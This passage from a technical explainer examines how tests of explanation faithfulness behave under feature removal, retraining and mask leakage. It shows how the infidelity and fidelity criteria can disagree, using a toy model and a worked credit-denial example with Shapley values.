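The researchers offer two possible reasons. Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients may have failed to identify the features that matter for accuracy, or the retrained networks may have reconstructed the missing features from the remaining ones. The second seems more likely for the collisions, since only eight of the 16 features are independent and both methods clearly beat random orders when the network stayed fixed.

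A straight line isn't necessarily chance level here either. Suppose 16 features store eight facts, each of them twice. Removing eight features at random has a 23% chance of destroying a given fact, because both copies must be removed. If error rises in proportion to the facts lost, a ranking whose curve follows the straight line does about twice as much damage as a random one after eight removals. The researchers compared signed and absolute rankings but did not retrain with random ones, so the results don't show whether the explanations beat chance.

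Retraining also changes what the test measures. A fixed network may rely entirely on one of two identical features, and an explanation that identifies that feature is faithful. If the feature is masked, a retrained network can use the other one instead, so the test gives the explanation no credit. The test with retraining shows which information is hard to replace. This helps in deciding what data to collect, but it isn't the same as faithfulness.

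The mask itself can also leak information. If an explanation always blanks the oxygen atoms, a retrained solubility model can still count the blanked atoms to infer how many oxygens the molecule had. *F-Fidelity* points out that the shape of the removed region can reveal the answer. This leakage may be one reason why retraining almost completely reversed the correct ranking for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100.

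### When the criteria disagree

Some disagreements would remain even with a perfect replacement value and perfectly matched random masks. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) constructs a model with four features for which three common criteria each prefer a different explanation. With all four features, the model outputs 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1.

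One criterion, infidelity, is the average squared error of an explanation's importance scores when they are used to predict how much the output will change. Here, the changes come from removing single features. The other two criteria are Fidelity+ and Fidelity− for the two features with the highest scores.

| Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Fidelity− (lower is better) | Fidelity+ (higher is better) |
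|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| Second and third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| Third and fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The third and fourth features are largely redundant. Removing the third alone lowers the output by only 2 and removing the fourth alone lowers it by only 1, but removing both lowers it by 19. A comparison with chance can't show which explanation is best, because subtracting the same random mean from every pair leaves their order unchanged.

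Shanklin and colleagues argue that the criteria disagree because faithfulness is only partly specified. The same mask can be read to mean that the output depends on the named parts, or that those parts are enough to produce it. Researchers have to choose which claim to test, and should base that choice on what the explanation is for. For regression, they also have to decide which direction of change counts in the explanation's favour.

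Their main example is credit. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons by Shapley value. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values are then 2 each for credit history and credit use, 3 for missed payments and 2.5 for inquiries, so a lender giving two reasons would cite missed payments and inquiries.

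If these are the only four factors, replacing a random pair with an approved applicant's values lowers the score by 6.1 on average, and so does keeping a random pair and replacing the other two. The gaps over chance are calculated using this average.

| Reasons named | Fidelity+ | Gap | Fidelity− | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments and inquiries | 5.5 | −0.6 | 4 | 2.1 |
| Credit history and credit use | 4 | −2.1 | 5.5 | 0.6 |
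| Credit history and missed payments | 7 | 0.9 | 6.5 | −0.4 |

The notice chosen by Shapley value is the best possible pair by Fidelity− but worse than chance by Fidelity+. It also leaves out the two most useful single corrections, credit history and credit use. Fixing either would lower the score by 4, more than fixing either of the factors the notice names. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use incorrectly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

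Ranking factors by their individual effects would fix this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one alone changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. US rules require the stated reasons to be accurate but don't specify how to divide a joint effect. A lender therefore has to justify its method by what the notice is meant to help applicants do.
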